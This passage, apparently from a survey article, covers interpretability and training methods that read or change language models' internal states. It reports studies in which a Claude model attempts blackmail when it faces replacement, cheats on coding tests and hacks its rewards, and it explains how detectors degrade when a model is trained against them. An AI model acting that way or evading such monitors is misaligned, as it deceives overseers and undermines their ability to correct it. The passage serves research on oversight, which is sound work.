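Planted hints are easy to study but do not represent every kind of reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation or make a complicated plan without writing out the intermediate steps. The chain of thought is likely to be most informative for those harder tasks. But during training, a habit can disappear from the text while the model keeps it. The Qwen model in the number game, for example, stopped commenting on its failed attempts but went on searching in the same way.

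An admission in the chain of thought is usually much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and its chain of thought admits the cheating in 25 of those 100 and never contains a false admission. Every admission then identifies a real case, but the absence of one lowers the chance that the model cheated only from 10% to about 7.7% (75 in 975). If the chain of thought admitted 90 of the 100 cases, the absence of an admission would lower the chance to about 1.1%. An overseer therefore needs to know how often cheating is admitted before treating a missing admission as evidence of honest work, and that rate can change with every round of training.

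## Activation studies of internal states

A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for a state that the model never mentions in its text. Most of the detailed work comes from Anthropic, whose researchers have searched Claude for patterns related to emotions, for something like the contents of conscious thought, and for an ability to notice changes in its own activations. They also altered the activations and observed how the output changed, which is usually more informative than reading them alone.

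### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe starts with labelled examples, such as 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 dishonest ones. The researcher records the model's activations for each answer and trains the probe to find weights that separate the two groups. With three activations h₁, h₂ and h₃, three weights and a constant b, the probe computes

P(dishonest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + b))

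If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 1, and b is −1, the weighted sum plus b is 0.6 and the probability is about 0.65. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations. It can detect only the property that the researcher chose to label.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large collection of patterns, known as features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Its training minimises

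(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how heavily the second term counts. Suppose that the activations are (3, 4) and that the features are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild the activations exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so training favours C alone. Somebody then has to work out what C means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

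Steering means adding a chosen pattern v to the activations h and letting the network carry on from

h + αv

where α is the strength. If v really represents sadness, a positive α should make the output sadder and a negative α should make it less sad.

A probe can be accurate even when the activation it reads has no effect on the model's output. For example, a network might compute an activation of 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, then copy it to two places, only one of which later layers use. A probe on the unused copy would still classify every statement correctly. Changing each copy in turn would show which one affects the output. Steering experiments, which add a pattern to the model's activations, also need controls, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a model. The evidence is strongest when a researcher predicts a particular change and the chosen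 pattern produces it, but other patterns of the same size do not.

### Emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions. They asked for characters who felt the emotion but told the model not to use its name or direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral conversations, and treated what remained as that emotion's vector, or activation pattern.

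The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers.

To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

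The most striking results concern misbehaviour. In one scenario, Claude handles a company's email and learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model here, because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In another scenario, Claude must write a function that adds up a list faster than Python can. The test lists happen to contain evenly spaced numbers, so a shortcut formula passes the tests but fails on other lists. At a strength of 0.05, the added pattern is 5% as large as the model's typical activations:

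| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% under strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% under strong steering towards it.

These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation, and the other emotions provide a partial control. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotion alone doesn't explain it. Strong steering towards anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. However, the main results compare emotion vectors with one another and not with random vectors of the same size, so there is some doubt about how much any disturbance of that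 size would have changed the model's behaviour.

In the researchers' example of cheating under "desperate" steering, the model's text showed no sign of desperation, so an overseer who read only the written reasoning would have missed it. The "calm" vector reduced cheating and blackmail but made Claude more sycophantic, as did "happy" and "loving". Steering away from all three made it harsher, so the results do not suggest a simple way to give a model a healthier temperament.

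Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the finished model with the version before post-training. On neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, post-training increased the activation of vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and reduced that of "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". Post-training therefore changed activations as well as outputs, though the comparison can't separate the effect of rewards from that of the rest of post-training.

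Other groups had already found emotion patterns in other models and used them to steer the emotional tone of text. The blackmail and cheating results are harder to check because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. The Luo Lab at Stanford thinks the experiments point to a useful kind of psychiatric monitoring for language models, but considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotion in brains from them.

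### Global workspace theory and the Jacobian lens

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, movement and language, which work mostly in isolation. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" from which all the processors can read it. You can then talk about it, remember it or reason with it. The workspace holds very little at once, so most processing stays unconscious. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later described how networks of neurons with long connections could form this workspace. In their version, information enters it through ignition, a sudden jump from weak local activity to strong activity across much of the brain.

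Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether Claude has anything similar. They started from the idea that people can usually put conscious thoughts into words, and looked for patterns that make a model likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activations would change the final layer's activations, and averages this over positions in 1,000 texts:

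J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

word scores = W × J × h

Here h stands for the activations at the layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The averaging matters because a pattern may promote a word in only one odd context. A pattern that raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in each of 100 contexts has an average effect of 0.5, while one that raises it by 1.5 in one context and has no effect in the other 99 has an average effect of only 0.015. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for what a few of these word patterns can express together.

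The lens finds patterns that lead to words, so, as expected, these patterns affect what the model reports. More interestingly, they also play a role in silent reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5.

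The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They built a probe for each hidden intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of cases. This fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space patterns at their original values.

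Global workspace theory predicts that routine processing can bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages, swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with that for "French", and compared several tasks. The model called the language French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in every task, so a probe would have given the same reading for each, and only the swap showed which tasks used the pattern.

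They then removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but the model could still judge sentiment and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold. This fits the earlier point that written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do without it.

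The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory describes:

- It behaves like a workspace only in a middle band, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.
- It has a limited capacity. About 25 word patterns are active at once, and they never explain more than 10% of the variance. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six remain readable.
- Later layers amplify its patterns up to ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) specialise in passing them on.

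### How close the match is

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark but list important differences from the brain's workspace. The brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The J-space also shares its units with everything else the model represents, whereas in their theory the workspace has its own neurons. Their praise is not a replication of the finding, and Anthropic invited their commentary, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. They also discussed the work with one of its researchers while it was in progress.

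Their questions did lead to better tests. They had objected that the first draft didn't demonstrate ignition, so Gurnee and colleagues blended the input patterns for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other. The theory predicts this, but the activations as a whole switched almost as sharply as the J-space did, so the switch could be a general property of the network rather than a sign of entry into a workspace.

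The lens is limited as an oversight tool because it can detect only concepts that fit in a single token, some of its readings make no sense, and a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as continuing in Spanish does. It can still be revealing. In a blackmail test of the finished Sonnet 4.5, the model wrote that it was being tested in 71% of runs. Removing patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced that share to 3% and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which its score alone would not have shown.

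Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on subjective experience.

### Noticing an inserted concept

In studies of naturally occurring states, nobody knows for certain what state the model was in. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded the activations that a concept produced, subtracted the average for other concepts, and added the result to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In an example VentureBeat reports, the concept was betrayal, and Claude described "something that feels like an intrusive thought about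 'betrayal'".

Steering tends to make a model write about the injected concept, so the model could detect the injection by reading its own words. Lindsey therefore looked for answers in which the model reported an injected thought before it had named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models he tested. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, according to the summary in Knowledge Atlas. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and depends on context. At that rate, a model's failure to report an injection is weak evidence that there was none, just as its failure to admit cheating is weak evidence that it worked honestly.

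Other researchers have found similar effects in open-weight models. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), report moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Their main experiments tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B. Detection was best when the model played its post-trained assistant role, so post-training seems to bring out the ability. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addressed the timing problem by injecting concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it read earlier text. The model generated no text during the injection, so it had no words of its own from which to infer the concept.

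Some apparent detections of injected thoughts reflect a general bias toward answering "yes" rather than introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about an injected thought with a factual question whose answer was no. In small open models, injections made "yes" more likely by the same amount for both questions, across 40 combinations of layer and strength. The paper acknowledges that this may not happen in much larger models such as Claude Opus 4.

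*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three models could identify which of ten tokens had received an injected concept, a test they could not pass through a general tendency to say yes. On tokens that did not appear in the training set, all three exceeded the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy was low when the concept's name replaced a token and nothing was injected, so the models weren't simply detecting an odd word.

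However, when Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test in large open models, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they found that the models could often tell that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, if a person felt uneasy without knowing why, her report would be poor evidence about the cause.

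Work by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a model may fail to name an injected concept because the injection never reached the J-space. They began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Its default guess was "elephant", a word that the lens had already shown while the model was reading the prompt. Injecting a different J-space pattern while it read the prompt changed the guess in most trials, but injecting the part of a concept's pattern outside the J-space had little effect. Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection, the experiment tested only whether Claude could name the concept.

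### What a label leaves open

Only the injection studies have a record of the true state, because the researchers created it. When a state arises by itself, the labels used to train a probe come from the text or instructions that produced the state. A deception probe trained on models that were told to lie may therefore respond to the instruction rather than to deception. Asking the model about its state is not a reliable check, because questionnaire answers predicted behaviour poorly.

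The researcher also chooses the vector's name. Besides "desperate", the "desperate" vector promotes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", and it became active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens with work still to do. "Running out of options" would describe these cases about as well, and under either name one would expect more cheating on an impossible task. Researchers could test which name fits better by comparing the vector's activity in situations that are hopeless but unhurried with its activity in ones that are urgent but promising.

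Probes can also work on text like their training data but fail on other kinds. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to recognise a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same five kinds as the training dialogues, it picked the right emotion from 15 options 39–83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of their dialogues.

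It is also unclear whose state a pattern describes. In another version of the blackmail scenario, the executive plans to restrict what Claude can do. The "desperate" vector jumped when Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, and it was active again when Claude reasoned about the coming restrictions. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the Assistant, which is the character that post-training teaches the model to play. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author. A novelist can feel calm while writing a desperate character, but the Assistant, unlike a character in a novel, can take actions such as sending emails. Whether the desperation belongs to the model or to the Assistant may not matter for predicting what the system will do, but it does matter for the claim that the model feels desperate.

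### False alarms when a state is rare

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as live monitors that trigger extra checks. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of the texts in which a state occurs, raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, and runs on 10,000 texts. If the state occurs in 1% of them, the numbers are:

| | State present | State absent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 100 | 9,900 |
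| Alarms | 95 | 495 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. If the state occurred in 20% of the texts, about 83% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A developer who tests a probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers will therefore greatly overestimate how often its alarms will be correct in use, where deception is presumably rare.

The developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be correct at a 1% base rate. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 78% of the texts that set off both alarms would contain the state. But two probes that read the same activations will often make the same mistakes, so a different kind of check, such as a human reading the transcript, would add more. A probe whose alarms are correct 16% of the time can still be good enough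 for choosing which transcripts to read, but it is far too unreliable for automatically punishing a model. Training against a probe also raises other problems.

### When to call a pattern a belief or an emotion

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a philosophy paper from 2024, proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it should mostly match the facts in areas the model knows about.
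- Coherence: it should fit together logically, so that a model does not represent both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- Use: the model should act on it.

A probe can meet the first condition but fail the last, use, as it does when it reads a copy of an activation that the model ignores. The J-space patterns do well on use, because changing them changes the model's answer. There is also some evidence of coherence. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. The evidence for uniformity is weaker. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Across 16 kinds of question, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength.

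Even a pattern that met all four conditions in such tests would not be a belief unless it also represented a claim that could be true or false. The lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they fit together. The model might be treating it as a fact that the animal is a spider, or only considering the possibility. Researchers would need to find how the model represents the whole statement, then show that changing this representation from true to false changes its answers to many different questions to match.

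Dehaene and Naccache use two criteria for conscious processing. Information must be available to the whole system for flexible use, and the system must monitor itself, for instance by detecting its errors and recognizing the limits of its knowledge. They see clear signs of availability in Claude but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. The injection results fit this assessment, since the model detected only one disturbance in five.

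For emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues claim only that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that patterns for emotion concepts make it behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. The Tylenol test and the steering results support this. A stronger claim would require something like the persistence of human emotion, which the vectors lack. Someone who has just had terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words it is processing or about to write. The model could still look up an earlier emotion through attention when needed, so the missing persistence might be a difference in design more than proof that Claude has nothing like an emotion.

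Adding a certain pattern at 5% of the usual size raises blackmail from 22% to 72%, and an engineer can describe this main result without any psychology. Psychology is useful when it predicts what else the pattern will do. For example, global workspace theory led researchers to expect, correctly, that swapping "Spanish" for "French" would change the model's answers but not the language in which it continued the passage. Theories of emotion have been less useful so far. The emotion vectors vary mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, as human emotions do, but Sofroniew and colleagues think a much simpler analysis of the emotion words themselves might find the same. The comparison with people can also mislead developers. If they expected desperation to last, as it does in people, they might check for it only at the end of a task, when the vector had already faded.

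## Training experiments that reward or penalise internal states

A developer who can read a state from a model's activations can also use that reading in training, to reward good states or penalise bad ones. Byrnes's argument against behaviourist rewards is one reason to try this. Researchers have already used activations to help train models, with useful results, though the rewards in their experiments depend less on the trained model's own internal states than one might expect.

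### A probe that rewards corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire (*Features as Rewards*, 2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking every claim in a long answer normally requires a strong model with a search engine, which is expensive to run at every training step. They replaced most of that checking with probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

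The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemma answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out each factual claim and searched the web to check it. The researchers used these labels to train two probes. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates from Gemma's activations how likely each claim is to be false.

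When that estimate is high enough, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate conversation and must maintain, retract or correct it. If it had dated a treaty to 1921 instead of 1923, for example, it could repeat the date, admit that the date is doubtful, or give the right one. Two further probes score the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. The researchers had trained these on replies that Gemini had graded. The reward for a reply is

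reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores each reply's legibility and relevance from its text. If all three factors run from 0 to 1, a clear and relevant reply with a probe score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8. A garbled reply that the probe overrates at 0.9 gets only 0.09 if its legibility is 0.1.

After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting its corrections while it was still writing, which led to fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 came from the errors that the corrections themselves fixed. The system generates 32 candidates for each correction and uses the probes to choose among them. The untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring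 and its own corrections inserted, so much of the benefit does not require the reward.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. Its scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, although its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. A weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final count of hallucinations, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently labels a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes will learn the same error and the evaluation will not detect it. Prasad and colleagues audited many of the labels by hand to limit this problem.

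The clearest argument for reading activations comes from a comparison that involved no training. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write up to 256 corrections for each error, then chose among them either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate each one from 1 to 10. With all 256 available, the corrections chosen with the probes were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen by Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that its ratings did not reflect. Using the probes to compute rewards also cost less, at about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, whereas the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

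### Whose activations the probe reads

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the reply, not those of the model being trained. The trained model can affect these activations only by changing what it writes, so the reward depends entirely on visible text. The reward is therefore still behaviourist in Byrnes's sense, much like the output of an ordinary reward model. A model that represented a correction as false but wrote it anyway would earn the same reward as one that represented it as true.

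This hardly matters for hallucinations, because the developer wants a true text and can check whether it is true. It matters a great deal for deception, because a sincere answer and a manipulative one can consist of the same words, and a frozen copy that reads those words then has the same activations for both.

Prasad and colleagues froze the copy so that the model could not learn to evade the probes by changing its own activations. To check whether the probes still worked on the trained model, they used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with activations from the original Gemma and once with activations from the trained model. The chosen replies fixed or retracted almost the same shares of errors both times, so the probes still ranked the replies well.

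That check used a single training run. More importantly, the training never rewarded the model for changing what the probes would find in its activations, so the result provides little evidence of how well the probes would work if training did reward this. Prasad and colleagues think the model may still learn to evade the probes if developers train it for longer.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

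Developers can also use activations to predict what a model will learn from a set of preference data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) with Dolci, a public data set of paired preferred and rejected answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model, and looked for groups of features that were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If features related to refusing are more active in the rejected answers, for instance, training on the pairs should make the model refuse less.

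The researchers then tested these predictions by training the model on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed, but predictions about particular kinds of prompt accounted for only 58%. The method also showed that some pairs taught the model to comply with harmful requests and others taught it to agree with users' speculation about physics, which developers would not want.

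To remove such a lesson, the researchers can subtract a score for the concept from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here s(x, y) measures how strongly answer y expresses the concept, as read from activations, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose an answer with a lot of bold type gets a reward of 3 and a plain answer with the same content gets 2. If their scores for bold type are 1 and 0, a λ of 1 lowers the bold answer's reward to 2, so the model no longer gains anything by using bold type. A negative λ rewards the concept instead.

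This correction worked best for safety. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, ordinary DPO on Dolci made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. With the corrected reward, they usually refused more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and kept most of DPO's accuracy gains. Other methods were less consistent. Inoculation prompting, which had helped in only one of the two replications of Anthropic's cheating study, did not consistently improve results here either.

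Removing one habit without affecting others was much harder. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold type, they often reduced emojis and tables too. Using individual features from the sparse autoencoder was more precise but removed less of the habit. Of four narrower problems, including the agreement with speculative physics, only the habit of adding made-up links to answers on sensitive subjects fell by a statistically reliable amount. General sycophancy barely changed as they increased λ, and large values made the model less accurate.

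Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to their formula, which treats the reward as a sum of independent concepts. Sycophancy is not independent of the other behaviours developers care about. A developer may want a model to stop accepting false premises but stay polite and still agree with users who are right. If the same pattern of activations is involved in all three behaviours, subtracting it will affect them all.

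DPO also learns from answers already in the data set, so training never rewards the model for writing new answers that fool the concept score. That is a practical advantage, but these experiments don't show how reliable the score would be in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers during training.

### Adding an unwanted trait during training

In *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues directly changed a model's activations during training. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, they averaged the model's activations over answers that showed the trait and over answers that didn't, then subtracted the second average from the first. They then fine-tuned the model on data that would normally teach it the trait, adding the vector to its activations throughout training and removing it afterwards.

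Adding a sycophancy vector during training can keep a model from becoming more sycophantic because it reduces how much the weights must change to fit flattering data. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its answers and the training data contain flattery in 60%. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the model's rate towards 60%. If the added vector already raises the rate to 60%, the model fits the flattery in the data without changing its weights much. When the developer removes the vector, the rate should fall back to around 20%. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

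Chen and colleagues reported that changing a model's internal states during training kept unwanted traits from developing and did less damage to general ability than steering the finished model away from them. But their models learned by imitating example answers, so the experiment involved no reward. Bhalla and colleagues point out that earlier studies of such methods mainly used small data sets designed to teach unwanted behaviour.

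They therefore tried steering in a fuller training process. In one test, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to teach a trait such as overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. Steering towards the trait during training greatly reduced it in the finished model, as did inoculation prompting and the corrected reward, though the effect varied by trait.

Steering was less successful when the researchers used a refusal vector on the original Dolci data to make models refuse more harmful requests. After training with the vector, adding it to the model's activations had a weaker effect on refusals than before. Computing a new vector from the trained model only partly solved the problem. Adding the vector only while the model processed rejected answers kept the vector more usable and gave better results.

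Strengthening a trait can also lower a model's benchmark scores. When Bhalla and colleagues used a playfulness vector to reward that trait, the model became steadily more playful as they raised the reward's weight, but its scores fell roughly in proportion.

### A model that sets its own reward

A much simpler method is to ask a model to rate its own answer and use the rating as the reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) tried this with Qwen3.5-2B, a small post-trained model. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, its welfare, the risks of AI and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it had to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the runs, the model was only asked for a rating. In the other half, it was also told that it was being trained and could use this chance to shape itself.

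Each of the 600 training steps used four prompts with 16 answers to each. As in RLVR, the algorithm made an answer more likely if its rating was above the average for that prompt. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so a higher number did not earn it a higher reward. But the model could learn to write answers that it would rate highly.

Zhong repeated the training with 60 random seeds, which changed the random choices made during training but not the starting model or the order of the prompts. The results differed widely. Some models described human-like feelings, while others professed love for the universe, sounded like party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated words. In a clear case of reward hacking, one wrote that its answer was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". The original model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, but trained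 versions claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

Many of the trained models also said that they had feelings or were conscious, which the original model had always denied. But some of them said yes to almost any question, a bias that psychologists call acquiescence and look for in questionnaires. Zhong filtered these models out before comparing the rest. He calls the work mostly a toy project and notes that he did not test most of his design choices separately. The work also covers only one very small model.

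The experiment nevertheless shows that an unguided rating may do little to constrain the result. Without criteria or an outside check, small chance differences in the early ratings could determine which style the algorithm strengthens, and that style might then change the ratings. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories, although they favoured stories by models of their own character only slightly. Zhong did not test whether such a feedback loop caused the personas to diverge.

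Self-judgement can work better when the task is more structured. In *SERL* (2025), a model compares its own answers in pairs, and each answer's reward depends on how it fares against the others. A second reward encourages consistent judgements. The method raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B's answers beat a reference model's from 52.4% to 59.9%. Comparing two answers to the same request is a narrower task than deciding what reward one deserves, and the benchmark gave the researchers an outside measure of success.

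Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, though. According to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a model that is confidently wrong may reward its own mistake and so strengthen it. The paper attributes this partly to noise in the ratings, rewards that follow the model's own predictions too closely, and the model's tendency to overrate wrong answers more than it underrates right ones. Self-ratings can therefore be useful where developers can check the results another way, but they are a poor substitute for measuring the model's internal states. Self-ratings are outputs, and in the comparison by Prasad and colleagues, the model's ratings were less informative than its activations.

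### When training weakens the detector

Suppose that a developer does penalise a state in the trained model's own activations. Honest and dishonest solutions to a task both earn 1, because both pass the ordinary check. A detector flags 10% of the honest solutions and 90% of the dishonest ones, and each flag costs 1. The expected rewards are

honest: 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9

dishonest: 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1

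Honesty now has an advantage of 0.8, so training should make the model more honest. But the model could also get more reward if its dishonest solutions set off the detector less often. If training lowers their flag rate from 90% to 10%, their reward rises to 0.9, the same as for honest solutions, and the advantage is gone. Experiments have found that training against a detector can degrade it in this way.

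Once the two flag rates are equal, a larger penalty would not help, because the advantage of honesty equals the penalty multiplied by the difference between the rates. With a penalty of 2, the advantage is 1.6 while the detector works and 0 afterwards.

The developer may not notice that anything has gone wrong. If half of the solutions are dishonest at the start, the detector flags 50% of all solutions. A model that becomes completely honest brings this down to 10%. So does a model that remains dishonest half the time but whose dishonest solutions now set off the detector only 10% of the time. To tell these outcomes apart, the developer needs a measure that played no part in the training, such as a second detector that flags 10% of honest solutions and 80% of dishonest ones:

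| | Dishonest solutions | Flags from the training detector | Flags from the separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Model becomes honest | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Training detector fails | 50% | 10% | 45% |

The table applies only if the separate detector keeps working. Two probes on the same activations may fail together, so an audit should also use other evidence, such as hidden tests.

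### Protecting the measurement

Keeping a measure out of the reward does not fully protect it, because developers will want to act on its results. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a dishonest model 10% of the time, and a developer changes something and retrains after each failed audit. If ten training runs in a row produce dishonest models, and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Developers should therefore find and fix the cause of a failure rather than simply retrain until a model passes.

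OpenAI follows a similar rule for written reasoning. In September 2026, it said that its automated graders do not receive the chain of thought. They therefore cannot penalise an admission of cheating there, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to leave such admissions out. Rewards for the final answer can still change the reasoning indirectly, as they did with Qwen in the number game. If a developer finds cheating in the chain of thought and penalises it, the reward in effect depends on the reasoning.

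Another response is to retrain the probe on fresh examples from the current model. In the detector example, this might bring the flag rate for dishonest solutions back up to 90%, at least for a while. But someone has to label the new solutions as honest or dishonest. Prasad and colleagues could get such labels from Gemini and a search engine because the facts were public. For a hidden motive, the label is often what the developer wanted the probe to provide.

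*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) proposes combining behavioural methods with methods that examine a model's internal representations. Suppose that hidden tests catch 70% of dishonest solutions, a probe catches 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. If the probe degrades until it catches only 10%, they miss 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, which is still far less than the 90% the probe would miss alone. The benefit shrinks if both methods miss the same solutions.

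Keeping some measures out of training seems the most important of these responses, because developers need an independent measure to find out whether a retrained probe or a combination of methods is working. Studies of the training process also need one. For example, researchers can use Apollo Research's method for measuring training pressures only if they can already recognise the trait.

### How much psychology these methods use

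These experiments are described with many psychological terms. Prasad and colleagues call a probe's estimate the model's "belief" about a claim, but the method needs only an estimate that agrees well with Gemini's verdicts. No theory of how people form or revise beliefs determined what the probe reads, how the reward combines the scores, or when the model should retract a claim.

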